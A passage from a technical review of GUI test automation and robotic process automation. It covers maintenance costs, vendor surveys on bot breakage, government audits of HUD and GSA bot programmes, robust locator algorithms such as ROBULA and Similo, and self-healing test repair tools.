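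Saab had used the suite so little that it no longer ran on the current software. A researcher and a Saab expert spent two weeks on 22 scripts, some of which were shared helper scripts. They first updated the scripts from version 1.0 of the system to version 2.0, which took an average of 110 minutes per script. They then adapted the repaired scripts to a similar system for another airport, which took 23 minutes per script. Writing a script originally took 252 minutes on average.

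The large repair took longer partly because the test procedures had changed as well as the pictures. More than half of the time went into the scripts' logic, whereas in the smaller repair most of the time went into replacing pictures, which the researchers found easier. They also tried to predict the effort by comparing the old and new written test instructions, but their estimates had almost no correlation with the time each script took, so a team can't easily tell in advance which neglected tests will take long to repair.

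Alégroth and colleagues conclude that frequent small repairs take less time than one large repair after long neglect. Their comparison supports this only indirectly, because the smaller repair came second, when the pair had more practice and had moved all the pictures into one shared file. Small repairs are also needed more often. A small repair took 23 minutes per script and a large one 110, so five small repairs take slightly longer than one large one.

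The deciding factor is therefore how many scripts need repair at a time. Saab's staff thought that at most two a week would. For a suite of 70 tests and a development cycle of 60 weeks, that means about 46 hours of small repairs per cycle, against 128 hours for updating all 70 tests at the end. Because two people worked together, the labour would be double in both cases. Using similar assumptions, Alégroth and colleagues estimated that automation would become cheaper than Saab's manual testing after 180 weeks (about three and a half years) with regular upkeep, or 532 weeks (about ten years) with one large repair per cycle.

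Even in the better case, the wait is long because Saab spent only about 7% of project time on manual testing, which left little time for automation to save. At a hypothetical company that spends 20% of its time on testing, automation would break even after 45 weeks under the same model.

For the same study, the researchers interviewed three testers at Siemens Medical, where a team had automated about 100 of its 500 manual tests over several months. One tester said maintenance could take up to 60% of the time spent on the tool each week, including running the tests. Two of the three considered this workable and one did not. One trusted the tool, one trusted it "to 95 percent" and one did not trust it, but all three would have recommended it to other teams.

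Spotify began using visual GUI tests in 2011 and dropped them in most projects after several years. Alégroth and Feldt (2017), in *On the long-term use of visual gui testing in industrial practice*, interviewed five employees about why. One developer estimated that the tests never covered more than 10% of the application's functions. The tests found bugs, and maintaining them was manageable for the desktop application but not for the mobile versions, because the screens changed too often and each platform needed its own set of pictures.

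The tool's rare failures were another irritation. One employee estimated that about eight in 10,000 picture searches went wrong over a day. At that rate, a test with 100 searches would fail about 8% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Spotify replaced the tool with an interface built into the application, which lets tests operate the application without searching the screen. This approach is more robust, but it doesn't check what the user sees.

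The worst maintenance problem came from screens that Spotify did not control. Users could log in through Facebook, so some tests had to operate Facebook's pages, and one employee recalled a time when all he did was update the tests' pictures of those pages. He said Facebook changed its pages about as often as Spotify changed its own, but "we have no idea when and what they change". Companies that run RPA bots on their suppliers' websites have the same problem.

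## RPA in companies: surveys, case studies and audits

When an end-to-end test breaks, a developer loses some time, but when a bot breaks, invoices may go unpaid, because bots work on live records. They often do this in software that belongs to a supplier or another department. Daase, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainability in Robotic Process Automation*, distinguish attended bots, which an employee starts and watches, from unattended bots, which run on a server on a schedule or in response to an event. An employee will see an attended bot stop, but an unattended bot can stop overnight and may go unnoticed until someone misses its work. Daase and colleagues also warn that a company with many bots can suffer a significant loss when several fail at once because they share one faulty system.

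Companies' bots mostly run on private systems, so outsiders can't easily rerun old bots on new software the way Zhang and colleagues did with public websites. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and government audits, which are weaker on how often bots break but much better on what happens afterwards.

### Three surveys and their sponsors

The best-known figure on bot breakage is that 45% of firms deal with broken bots at least weekly. It comes from a survey that the software company Tricentis commissioned from the consulting arm of the research company Forrester and announced in *Study finds a significant impact of ineffective bot resiliency* (2020). People usually credit the figure to Forrester. Tricentis sells testing and RPA tools, which it advertises as easy to maintain. The announcement omits the number of respondents, which QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms'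 success in scaling RPA* gives as 271 decision-makers at US companies that already used RPA.

Two other vendors ran similar surveys. Pegasystems' *Survey* (2019) covers 509 decision-makers in six countries, at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Pegasystems sells a broader kind of process automation and called bots "band-aids" in the survey announcement. Robocorp (2022) surveyed RPA users in IT teams online in May 2022. Robocorp is an RPA vendor and was promoting a "Gen2" product as less fragile.

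| Survey | Who answered | How often bots broke | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasystems, 2019 | 509 decision-makers in six countries | 87% had some failures: 44% a small amount, 37% a moderate amount, 6% quite a large amount | 41% said managing bots took more time and resources than expected |
| Tricentis, 2020 | 271 US decision-makers | 45% dealt with breakage weekly or more often | A repair usually took a day |
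| Robocorp, 2022 | RPA users in IT teams, number not given | 69% had broken bots at least once a week | 41% said a repair took over five hours |

The two surveys asked different people, so the rise from 45% to 69% doesn't show a trend. IT staff who repair bots probably hear about more breakages than executives do. Robocorp gives no sample size in its press release or its summary, where it writes that the results "validated many of our assumptions". It reports that 84% of respondents in finance and 80% in healthcare had weekly breakages, but these could be shares of 200 people or of 20. In the same two sectors, 48% and 44% said that a repair took 24 hours or more. Both shares are higher than the 41% of all respondents who reported repairs of over five hours, which is hard to interpret without the number of respondents in each sector.

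None of the three announcements defines a broken bot, so the term could cover failures caused by an expired password or a server outage as well as those caused by a renamed button. QA Financial reports that application changes and system issues were leading causes in the Forrester survey, but gives no percentage for either.

The bigger problem is that the two weekly figures count firms rather than bots. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had 119 active bots in December 2022, according to its Office of Inspector General's audit *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). If each bot broke once a year, GSA would have more than two breakages a week and would belong with the 69%. An organisation with seven equally reliable bots would have one breakage about every seven weeks. A weekly figure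 is therefore weak evidence of how fragile a single bot is unless the survey also reports how many bots each firm runs.

The repair times have a similar gap, because they don't separate time spent working on the bot from time spent waiting for someone to fix it. A bot that was out of action for a day may have needed eight hours of work, or half an hour of work after a long wait for the right person. More staff would help with long repairs, while long waits would require having someone on call.

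Frequent breakage doesn't seem to make most users regret RPA. In the Pegasystems survey, 67% said robotic automation was more effective than they had expected, and only 8% said it was less effective. Respondents expected their bots to last about three years, but this was largely a guess, since their programmes were only 1.8 years old on average.

### Where "30 to 50% of projects fail" comes from

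A second popular figure is that 30–50% of RPA projects fail. The earliest traceable source is a 2016 brochure, *Get ready for robots*, in which the consultancy EY wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY did not define failure or say how many projects it had seen. It also said that clients often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it probably saw a higher share of failures than a typical sample would contain.

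Three years later, a notice for EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) presented the same range as the finding of "an EY study".

Academic papers give similar failure rates. Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, put the rate at around 50%, and Ríos, Peña and Agnese (2025), in *The Rise of Robotic Process Automation in Chile*, write that up to 50% of projects could fail. Both cite work by Herm and colleagues instead of EY, so their figure may come from a separate source. EY's range isn't based on a sample, and repetition doesn't make it more reliable. Ríos and colleagues also cite a much more favourable Deloitte survey of more than 1,200 executives, in which 76% said RPA had met or exceeded their expectations.

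Even a reliable failure rate for RPA projects wouldn't measure how often interface changes break bots. EY's list of ten common mistakes in these projects includes choosing the wrong processes and forgetting about IT infrastructure, but not interface changes. The closest item is failing to decide who will run the bots once they are live.

### What consultants report

Kraus and colleagues interviewed six consultants who had worked on RPA projects at several companies. Three of them said that continuous changes to the surrounding applications were a considerable challenge. One said that even minor changes to a website's HTML can impair a bot that reads it, and that if the source data keeps changing, the constant adjustments "can ruin the business case".

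Six consultants are too few to show how common any of this is, and they may see more of a bot's first months than of its later use. But their account matches what researchers found in tests, and it also covers who does the repairs. Kraus and colleagues report that consultancies build bots quickly and sometimes maintain them too, in which case the client's employees never learn how to maintain them.

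One interviewee in Daase and colleagues' study, a solution architect and operations manager, described three arrangements for supporting bots. For some bots, a support team dealt with immediate problems before passing them to the developers. For others, the interviewee's company had trained the client's staff, and for the rest it did the work itself. In the Forrester survey, about two thirds of RPA work was done outside central IT. Contractors often built the bots, and technical staff in other departments usually maintained them. The people who first hear about a software upgrade may therefore have no contact with the people whose bots it will break.

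### A housing department that lost track of its bots

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started its RPA programme in 2018 and reported in March 2022 that 14 bots were in production, saving 13,644 hours of work a year. The department's inspector general checked these claims with the offices that were supposed to be using the bots and published the results in *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023).

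Only seven distinct bots had ever been in use, and they saved about 1,015 hours a year, or 7% of the reported total. Of the other seven, two had never worked in production and their offices had abandoned them, three were finished but unused, and two were parts of a process that HUD had already counted. The central IT office didn't know that the two abandoned bots were not operational, or that another bot was doing real work in an environment meant only for development and testing.

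HUD's RPA system could have shown all this, because it could store central logs of what every bot did and whether it succeeded. But it wasn't storing any, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor that ran the system had noticed. HUD's policy called for yearly assessments of each bot, but the IT office didn't carry them out. The policy had no procedures for handling requests to change a bot and no specific procedures for monitoring bots in operation.

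The HUD OIG audit shows that bots can be inactive without the people in charge knowing. The offices knew which bots they used, but central managers didn't ask them. A safeguard rule that has stopped matching would be even harder to notice, because no employee is waiting for its output. The audit doesn't attribute the inactive bots to interface changes, so it can't be used to estimate how often such changes break bots.

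Repairs were another weak point. Only two federal employees, both with other duties, managed the programme, and HUD relied heavily on contractors. When HUD stopped funding the main contract in March 2022, its staff had too little training and time to fix or change the existing bots properly. HUD kept the software licences anyway and planned to support the bots with its own employees and limited outside help.

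HUD's figures also show how little maintenance could cancel a small bot's benefit. The seven working bots saved an average of 145 hours a year each. If each repair took eight hours of work, 18 repairs would use up a year's savings. One bot, which sent survey forms to grant recipients, was expected to save only 24 hours a year, so three repairs would be enough. This calculation is hypothetical because HUD did not track what its bots cost, but it makes the consultant's remark about ruined business cases easy to believe.

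### Monitoring that existed only on paper

GSA had a much larger programme and, on paper, a careful one. Its security policy for RPA set out who should check the bots and how often. GSA OIG compared these requirements with what the agency did:

| The policy required | What GSA OIG found |
|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring, to raise an alert if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to | GSA never developed the ability to do it |
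| Weekly log reviews by each bot's custodian, the person who runs it, to find logic and processing errors | Custodians never had access to the logs |
| A yearly review of each bot's security controls and activities | GSA did not complete the reviews |
| A list of all bots that use a system, with their data flows, in that system's security plan | None of the 16 plans examined met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots at all |

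RPA managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a revised policy that dropped the first three requirements. GSA later made the fourth a suggestion, then agreed to make it a requirement again after the auditors objected.

The weekly reviews seem feasible. Covering 119 bots takes 6,188 reviews a year. At a guess of 15 minutes each, that is about 1,550 hours, or roughly three quarters of one full-time job, spread over many custodians. By comparison, GSA had claimed that its bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year. The more basic obstacle was that the custodians couldn't open the logs.

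HUD OIG cited GSA's programme as an example of what other agencies had achieved with RPA, but noted that it hadn't checked the numbers. Nine months later, GSA's inspector general reported that the agency had never verified the hours saved with the people who used the bots. Both agencies had counted bots and hours without asking users whether the bots worked, and similar figures from other programmes deserve the same suspicion.

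The missing lists matter most when software changes. A system's security plan is one place where the owner could learn that a bot depends on the system. If the plan doesn't mention bots, the owner has less reason to warn anyone before moving a button. GSA OIG chose its sample of plans by judgment, so the proportions may not hold for all 21 GSA systems that bots use.

### Bots that carry on with wrong data

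A footnote in the HUD OIG audit mentions a HUD bot in production that reportedly gave inaccurate results, and its user said the office might go back to doing the work by hand. HUD OIG doesn't give the cause. It could have been a changed screen, as with the exchange-rate bot that entered wrong data after a website changed, or a mistake in the bot's original logic.

GSA OIG warned that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA replied that its controls made such mass deletion "technically impossible" and that its bots can't delete or overwrite data unless programmed to. The auditors answered that they had described a general risk of RPA, not an incident at GSA.

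GSA's second assurance doesn't cover a wrong match. A bot that updates addresses has permission to overwrite records, so a rule about permitted actions won't stop it from typing an address into the wrong box. Reading the record back and comparing it with the source might catch the error.

Several things could keep such errors out of the public record. Survey respondents asked about "broken bots" may think only of bots that stopped. A company that finds wrong entries in its accounts can usually correct them without telling anyone outside. Some organisations also lack the logs they would need to count these errors. HUD stored no central logs, and the GSA employees who were supposed to look for processing errors every week had no logs to read. A lack of reported incidents at either agency would therefore be poor evidence that none had happened.

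### Keeping bots running

The standard advice on upkeep is that each bot needs an owner who knows which applications it depends on, hears about upgrades in advance and has a way to get the work done while the bot is down. Organisations that do all of this are harder to find.

The sources disagree most about who should own the bots. EY argued in 2016 that the business side should run them through a dedicated team, with IT providing infrastructure and helping to manage changes. It estimated that this team could become self-sufficient in six to nine months, and that an analyst needs at least two weeks of classes and two to three months of supervised work before building production bots. One of Kraus's consultants wanted a team with several roles, including a business analyst, a solution architect and a good developer. The article in The Enterprisers Project suggests that IT should perhaps stay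 involved, or at least teach business users to design sturdier bots. Whoever owns the bots, HUD's experience suggests that at least one permanent employee should be able to repair them before the contractor leaves.

Digital Workforce, a company that maintains bots for clients, accepts a bot only if it meets a set of design rules. The Enterprisers Project reports that these clients then choose how quickly each bot must be repaired, based on how important its work is. If one bot fails on Friday, the repair can wait until Monday, but if another fails, the client starts losing business immediately. The article also recommends having staff available for sudden failures and giving them troubleshooting documents.

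The Forrester study advised firms to identify pending application upgrades and buy self-healing tools. With a list of the applications each bot uses, the team can look up which bots to test before an upgrade goes live. This works for software that the company runs itself. For bots that use a supplier's website, the team can only check often and react quickly.

A register also has to record when a bot is retired. GSA had shut down 24 bots with 56 assigned custodians. It failed to remove access for 55 of the custodians within the 14 days its policy allowed, and eight still had access when the auditors checked. Two had kept access for more than four months to a bot that handled social security numbers. The programme's director said nobody had considered how to retire bots when setting up the programme.

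The manual fallback conflicts with the reason for buying bots. In the Forrester survey, employees took over the automated tasks when bots broke, which requires employees who have the time and still know the work. EY warned clients that they wouldn't realise the full savings unless they reorganised and released staff, because people otherwise drift into other tasks. A company that follows this advice completely may have nobody left to step in. Keeping a few people practised in the work reduces the savings, but is probably worth it for payments or legal deadlines.

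There is little evidence on how much any of these arrangements reduces breakage. Forrester found that firms with a central automation team automated 3.5 times as many tasks as firms without one, but this measures the size of a programme, not its reliability. Firms that were good at automated software testing were 1.3 times as likely to keep their bots running successfully. However, Tricentis, which paid for the study, sells automated testing software, and firms that are good at testing may also be better run in other ways.

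## Locators designed to survive change: how they work and how they score

Good upkeep shortens the time a bot or test stays broken, but researchers have also tried to prevent breakages by designing locators that keep working when the page changes. Their approaches include choosing a single locator more carefully, letting several locators vote, searching the new page for the element most like the old one, and putting permanent labels into the page. However, a locator that tolerates more changes can also match more wrong elements.

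### ROBULA: as little detail as possible

Simple recording tools often write down an element's whole route through the page, including details the script doesn't need. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Web Test Cases Aging by means of Robust XPath Locators*, work in the opposite direction. Their algorithm, ROBULA, starts with the XPath `//*`, which matches every element on the page, and adds detail only until one element is left. In their example, a test has to read a phone number from a small table with the ID "userInfo". In HTML, each row of a table is a `tr` element and each cell a `td` element. This table has three rows of two cells, and each second cell has a `title` attribute:

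| Row | First cell | Second cell | `title` of the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name: | John | `name` |
| 2 | Surname: | Doe | `surname` |
| 3 | Mobile: | 123456789 | `mobile` |

ROBULA proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces the star in `//*` with the tag of the target element, which gives `//td`. This matches all six cells, so ROBULA keeps it for further refinement.
2. It adds the target's attributes to `//td`, one at a time. `//td[@title="mobile"]` matches only the phone number, so ROBULA stops and returns this locator.
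3. If the cell had no useful attribute, ROBULA would try its position. `//td[2]` matches the second cell of every row, so ROBULA would then add the level above and repeat the same steps there. In the worst case it ends up with an absolute XPath.

ROBULA tries attributes before positions because attributes often contain meaningful names, while positions depend on the layout.

If the next release adds a "Gender" row above the phone number, ROBULA's locator still works. The browser plugin FirePath generates `//*[@id="userInfo"]/tr[3]/td[2]`, which would then return "Male". Another plugin, XPath Helper, generates a path that ends in `tr[3]/td[@title="mobile"]`, which would match nothing because the third row has no cell with that title. The title condition makes this locator fail visibly instead of returning the wrong cell.

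Leotta and colleagues tested ROBULA on 675 elements present in both an older and a newer release of six open-source applications. In the newer release, 199 of ROBULA's locators (29%) broke, compared with 452 absolute XPaths (67%) and 339 of FirePath's ID-based locators (50%). But ROBULA did worse than both on Claroline, the learning platform, because it often relied on link addresses, which changed between the releases.

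The successor, ROBULA+, avoids this mistake. According to its developers' page, *ROBULA / ROBULA+*, it ranks attributes by how stable they are likely to be, excludes some that are known to be fragile, and can use visible text or several attributes at once. Leotta, Stocco and Ricca (2016) report in *Robula+* that it reduced fragility by 63% compared with the locators of Selenium IDE, the free recording tool. In an earlier comparison by the same group, 78 ROBULA+ locators broke, compared with 107 for Selenium IDE, a much smaller reduction of 27%.

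Locators that rely on visible text break when that text changes. For the phone number, ROBULA+ generates `//*[contains(text(),'123456789')]`, which survives almost any change of layout but fails as soon as John gets a new number. A bot that has to read many people's numbers can't use it at all.

A fixed ranking of attributes can also be wrong for a particular site. *Sidereal* (Leotta, Ricca and Tonella, 2021) instead learns from an application's earlier versions which attributes tend to change. Across 611 locators in six applications, it produced 55% fewer broken locators than ROBULA+. An outsider may not have the earlier versions it needs.

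### Multi-locators: a weighted vote

Different locators tend to break on different changes, so a script can store several and compare their answers. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015), in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*, store five XPaths for each element: an absolute one, an ID-based one, and one each from Selenium IDE, ROBULA+ and an older algorithm by Montoto and colleagues. On the new page, every XPath that matches exactly one element votes for that element. An XPath that matches nothing or several elements doesn't vote. The score of an element e is

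v(e) = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wₖ)

where w₁ to wₖ are the weights of the locators that voted for e. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the locator's reliability. The element with the highest score wins.

After the "Gender" row appears, the absolute, ID-based and Selenium IDE locators all vote for the gender, and the other two vote for the phone number. If every locator has a weight of 0.5, the gender wins by 0.875 to 0.75. Leotta and colleagues suggest 0.25 for the absolute XPath, 0.5 for the ID-based one and 0.9 for the other three:

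- Gender: 1 − (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9625
- Phone number: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

The phone number now wins, although it has fewer votes. Leotta and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that the choice is correct, but the scores can't be probabilities, because only one of the two elements is right and their scores add up to almost 2. The formula also treats the locators' mistakes as independent, but here all three wrong votes have the same cause, the `tr[3]` in their paths, so a score of 0.99 doesn't justify 99% confidence.

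Each locator's weight in the experiment depended on how often that kind of locator had survived in the other five applications. The weighted vote failed for 55 of 675 elements (8%), compared with 78 (12%) for ROBULA+ alone. In 46 of the 55 failures, none of the five locators was right, so better weights could have saved at most nine more elements. Any larger improvement would have needed different locators.

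Of the 55 failed searches, 30 found nothing and 25 (3.7% of all searches) returned the wrong element. An error can also carry over into later releases, because the multi-locator replaces its broken XPaths with new ones that point to the element it chose. Of its 914 replacements, 66 were wrong.

### Similo: the most similar element wins

A multi-locator ignores any XPath that no longer matches a single element, even if most of it is still correct. Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based Web Element Localization for Robust Test Automation*, use such partial matches. Their algorithm, Similo, stores 14 properties of the old element, which they call the target, and compares them with the same properties of every visible element on the new page. A candidate C gets the score

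score(T, C) = Σ wᵢ × simᵢ(T, C)

where T is the target, simᵢ is the similarity of property i on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that property's weight. Similo returns the candidate with the highest score.

Tag, name, ID, visible text and neighbouring text each have a weight of 1.5. The other nine properties, such as class, link address, location and XPath, each have a weight of 0.5, so the highest possible score is 12. Some properties, such as the ID, count only if they are identical. The similarity of visible text falls with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, relative to the length of the longer text. The similarity of location falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a distance of 100 pixels.

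Here is a simplified example with three properties. The old page had a "Save" button, and the developers have since renamed it "Save changes", moved it by 40 pixels and put a "Delete" button in its place:

| Element on the new page | Tag (weight 1.5) | Text (weight 1.5) | Location (weight 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Save changes" button, 40 pixels away | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 2.30 |
| "Delete" button, in the old place | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 2.25 |
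| "Save" link at the bottom of the page | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

The script chooses the correct button by a narrow margin. If that button had moved by 60 pixels, its score would be 2.20 and the script would click "Delete".

With all 14 properties, the margin is usually wider. For one element on the UPS website, the right candidate scored 7.6 and all the others scored less than 4.7. But scores can also be close on real sites. Nass and colleagues used four equally weighted properties to analyse an error on the shopping site AliExpress. The old link said "Home & Garden" and the new one just "Home", but "Home Improvement" scored 3.21 against 3.12 for the right link. Kluge and Stocco found a similar error on Zoom's home page. After "Join" had changed from a link to a button, Similo chose "Sign Up Free", which was still a link.

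Nass and colleagues tested Similo on 801 elements from the home pages of 48 popular websites, using archived versions between one and five years apart. They chose these gaps to resemble those in the multi-locator study, so the two sets of results can stand side by side:

| Share of elements not found correctly | Six open-source applications (675 elements) | 48 popular websites (801 elements) |
|---|---|---|
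| Absolute XPath | 67% | 83% |
| ID-based XPath | 49% | 59% |
| Montoto and colleagues' algorithm | 22% | 47% |
| Selenium IDE | 16% | 51% |
| ROBULA+ | 12% | 39% |
| Multi-locator, weighted vote | 8% | not tested |
| Multi-locator, best possible vote | 7% | 27% |
| Similo | not tested | 11% |

Every locator that appears in both columns did worse on the popular websites, and the failure rate for ROBULA+ more than tripled. The gaps between versions were similar, so the kind of site probably explains most of the difference. A good score on a few open-source applications is therefore a poor guide to how well a locator will work on a large commercial site.

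Similo found 710 of the 801 elements and failed on 91. The "best possible vote" failed on 214, even though it counts as a success whenever any one of the five XPaths is right, which no real voting rule could guarantee. Nass and colleagues don't separate elements that Similo missed from those it matched wrongly, but Similo returns its best candidate however low the score, so practically all 91 failures must have been wrong matches. That is 11% of the searches, about three times the multi-locator's 3.7%, although the two figures come from different sites.

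Because few teams leave a test untouched for years, Kluge and Stocco built a larger benchmark from 30 websites, with four months between versions. It contains 10,376 pairs of old and new elements, and Similo found exactly the right element in 99.0% of them. Most of these pairs were easy because an ordinary locator still worked. Similo found the right element in 95.8% of the 2,012 pairs with broken locators.

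Kluge and Stocco then tuned the weights and comparison methods automatically, which raised this to 98.8%. The tuned version relies mainly on names, visible text and an attribute that gives an element's type. It gives no weight to the class and almost none to the absolute XPath. When they tuned it on older versions of the sites and tested it on newer ones, the results hardly changed.

They conclude from the 95.8% that developers would have to repair only about four in every 100 broken locators by hand. This is optimistic, because those four are wrong matches that somebody has to notice before repairing them. Both studies used only home pages, which consist largely of links, menus and headings. Buttons that delete an account or send a payment are usually on pages behind a login, which neither study tested.

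### Hooks: labels put there on purpose

Locators wouldn't have to rely on names and positions if every element had a permanent label. Test attributes serve this purpose, but developers have to add them by hand, and some changed on the live websites that Zhang and colleagues studied. De Luca, Fasolino and Tramontana (2024), in *Investigating the robustness of locators in template-based Web application testing*, automate the labelling for applications that build pages from templates, which are HTML files with gaps for the data.

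A program goes through all the templates and adds a numbered attribute, which they call a hook, to every tag. A button might get `x-test-hook-81`, for example. When developers later change a template, the program keeps the existing hooks and gives new tags the next free numbers. A locator then consists of the element's own hook and the hooks of some of the elements and templates around it. De Luca and colleagues use a to-do list as an example. A shortened version of the locator for the second task's "Mark as Done" button is

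`//*[@x-test-tpl-62]//*[@x-test-hook-73][2]//*[@x-test-hook-81]`

The first part identifies the template, the middle part the second row of the table and the last part the button.

The locator ignores classes, labels and tag names, so most redesigns don't affect it. It fails if developers move the button to a different template or replace it with a new one, which gets a new number. It can also match the wrong element. All the rows come from the same piece of template and share a hook, so the locator has to tell them apart by position. If someone adds a task at the top of the list, the second row belongs to a different task, and the script marks the wrong one as done.

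In an earlier trial of the method, students developed three small web applications over several releases. With locators from Katalon Recorder, a common recording tool, 16.6% of the tests broke, and with hooks none did. The applications were simple and had fewer than ten releases, only some of which changed the layout. De Luca and colleagues therefore designed a broader test, with 192 changes of 55 kinds in two open-source applications. They made these changes themselves, so the test can compare locators on each kind of change but can't show how often such changes occur in practice.

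The bigger limitation is that hooks, like test attributes, require the site owner's cooperation, because the program has to edit the application's source code. People who automate a site from outside usually have to rely on XPaths, voting or similarity.

### Finding nothing or finding the wrong thing

The published failure rates don't cover elements that developers have removed, because the ROBULA, multi-locator and Similo studies tested only elements that existed in both versions of the page. When an element has been removed, a locator should find nothing. Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in the preprint of their Similo paper that the algorithm will still return a match unless it has a minimum score. Similo can also return a wrong match when a page loads slowly, because it may choose among the elements that have already appeared.

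Removed elements could roughly double the number of wrong matches. Suppose a script uses 100 buttons and a redesign removes ten of them. At the 11% rate from the 48 websites, Similo would mismatch about ten of the remaining 90. It would also mismatch all ten removed buttons, for a total of about 20 wrong matches instead of the 11 expected from the published rate. A strict locator such as `//td[@title="mobile"]` would instead find nothing if the phone number were removed, and the script would stop.

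A minimum score would prevent some of these errors, but Nass and colleagues note that it is hard to set. If it is too high, Similo rejects correct elements that have changed a lot, and if it is too low, Similo accepts wrong ones. A minimum score also cannot pick out the element by itself, as Kluge and Stocco point out about VON Similo, a variant that groups elements which overlap on the screen. When its developers tested whether it could tell matching pairs of elements from non-matching ones, it recognised about 97% of the non-matching pairs. At that rate, about 24 wrong elements would still pass on a page with 800 elements.

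Another option is to stop the script when the two best scores are close. On the UPS site, the right element scored clearly higher than the others in all but one of the cases that Similo got right. In one case that it got wrong, the right element came fifth and didn't stand out from the rest. Results from one website aren't enough to tell how many wrong matches this rule would catch, but the rule would have stopped the script in the "Save changes" example and in the AliExpress case.

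Whether a tolerant locator is worth the risk depends on what happens after a wrong match. In a test, a wrong match usually wastes a developer's time, and it may hide a fault. Nass and colleagues accept that Similo makes tests less sensitive to unintended changes in the page, because they want these tests to check what a user can do. A bot that types into the wrong field can damage real records, so it is better for most bots to stop than to risk a wrong match.

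An agent safeguard can protect several elements at once, whereas a script has to choose one to click. In a preliminary benchmark by Kluge and Stocco, Similo ranked the right element first in 88% of cases and among the top five in 94%. A safeguard that required approval for all five would reduce missed buttons from 12% to 6%, but it would also interrupt the agent at four or five harmless elements for every dangerous one.

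## Self-healing tools: what they repair and what they get wrong

Sturdy locators delay breakage, but when a locator or step does break, a self-healing tool automatically replaces it so that the script can continue. A similarity algorithm such as Similo can find the new element, but the tool also has to detect the breakage and check whether its own repair was correct.

### The repair loop

Most of these tools go through roughly the same steps. Suppose a test clicks "Save" on a profile page, and a redesign renames the button "Save changes" and gives it a new ID:

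1. **Detect the failure.** The script looks for the old ID, finds nothing within the time limit and stops.
2. **Collect candidates.** The tool lists the elements that the script could have meant, such as "Save changes", "Delete" and "Cancel".
3. **Rank them.** It scores each candidate by its similarity to the old button, or a language model chooses one.
4. **Rewrite the step.** It puts the new ID into the script. Some tools can also add a wait, close a pop-up or insert a missing step.
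5. **Rerun the script.**
6. **Keep or reject the change.** If the script gets past the broken step, the tool keeps the change or shows it to a person. Otherwise it tries the next candidate, and after a set number of attempts it gives up.

The repair loop is weakest at detecting a break and at checking the fix. A locator that matches the wrong element raises no error, so the repair never starts. A tool that accepts any change that lets the script run could also accept one that makes it click "Delete".

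*Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a simple repair loop that needs no language model. When a stored locator fails, the tool discards it, searches the page for that one element, saves what it finds and retries the step. If it finds nothing, it fails the test and takes a screenshot. Joseph demonstrated the repair on one deliberately broken locator, which shows that the mechanism works but not how often it picks the right element.

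### Comparing the old version with the new one

Earlier research tools used the old version of the application as a guide. WATER, from 2011, runs a broken test on both the old version, where it still works, and the new one, then uses the differences to propose repairs. As Hammoudi and colleagues explain, it tries each repair and gives developers a ranked list of those that let the test finish. Developers choose the repair because a test can finish and still test something other than what its author intended.

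WATER recognises an element by its class, name and value, so it fails if all three have changed. WATERFALL, Hammoudi and colleagues' own tool, gets around this by applying WATER to every intermediate version in turn. Their example is the username field on a login page:

| Version | Class | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | `username` | `UsernameField` | `username_val` |
| First intermediate version | `UserClass` | `UsernameField` | `UserValue` |
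| Second intermediate version | `UserClass` | `user` | `UserValue` |
| New release | `UserClass` | `user` | `UserValue` |

WATER can't match the field between the old and new releases because none of the field's attributes is the same in both. The test finds the field by its name, so it breaks at the second intermediate version. Only the name changed in that version, so the other two attributes still identify the field.

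Across seven open-source applications, WATERFALL correctly repaired 4,420 of 4,948 locator breakages (89.3%), compared with 1,431 (28.9%) for WATER. The researchers inspected the repaired tests by hand and counted a repair as correct only if the test still did its original job.

However, WATERFALL reached 89.3% only with help. Whenever it failed to repair a breakage at an intermediate version, the researchers put in the correct repair, known from their earlier study, and continued. They made 794 such repairs, and another 528 breakages remained in the final releases. A developer would therefore have had to make 1,322 repairs by hand, compared with 3,517 when using WATER. That is 62% fewer, which is still a large saving, since Hammoudi had spent about 40 hours on 155 breakages in AddressBook, or over 15 minutes each.

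Imtiaz, Iqbal and Khan (2021), in *An automated model-based approach to repair test suites of evolving web applications*, translate recorded scripts into a model that doesn't depend on the recording tool. Their method compares the DOMs of the application's old and new versions, decides which tests are still usable and which are obsolete, and repairs the rest. On 528 scripts for seven applications, it repaired 83% of breakages, compared with 58% for WATER. They also checked that the repaired tests covered the same page elements as the originals and were equally good at finding faults, which is better evidence of a successful repair than a test running to completion.

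WATER's repair rate was 58% in this trial and 28.9% in the other. The difference may be partly because Hammoudi and colleagues used only its locator repair, while Imtiaz and colleagues also counted its repairs to outdated assertion values. The trials also differed in the applications they used and in how far apart the versions were. Repair rates are therefore comparable only between tools in the same trial.

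*Semantic Test Repair for Web Applications* (2023) presents Semter, which compares the meaning of elements as well as their attributes. This should help when "Log in" becomes "Sign in". If developers have added or removed a page, Semter explores the new version around the broken step to find another route. It repaired an average of 84% of breakages in six applications, significantly more than the three tools it was tested against.

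### Repair by a language model

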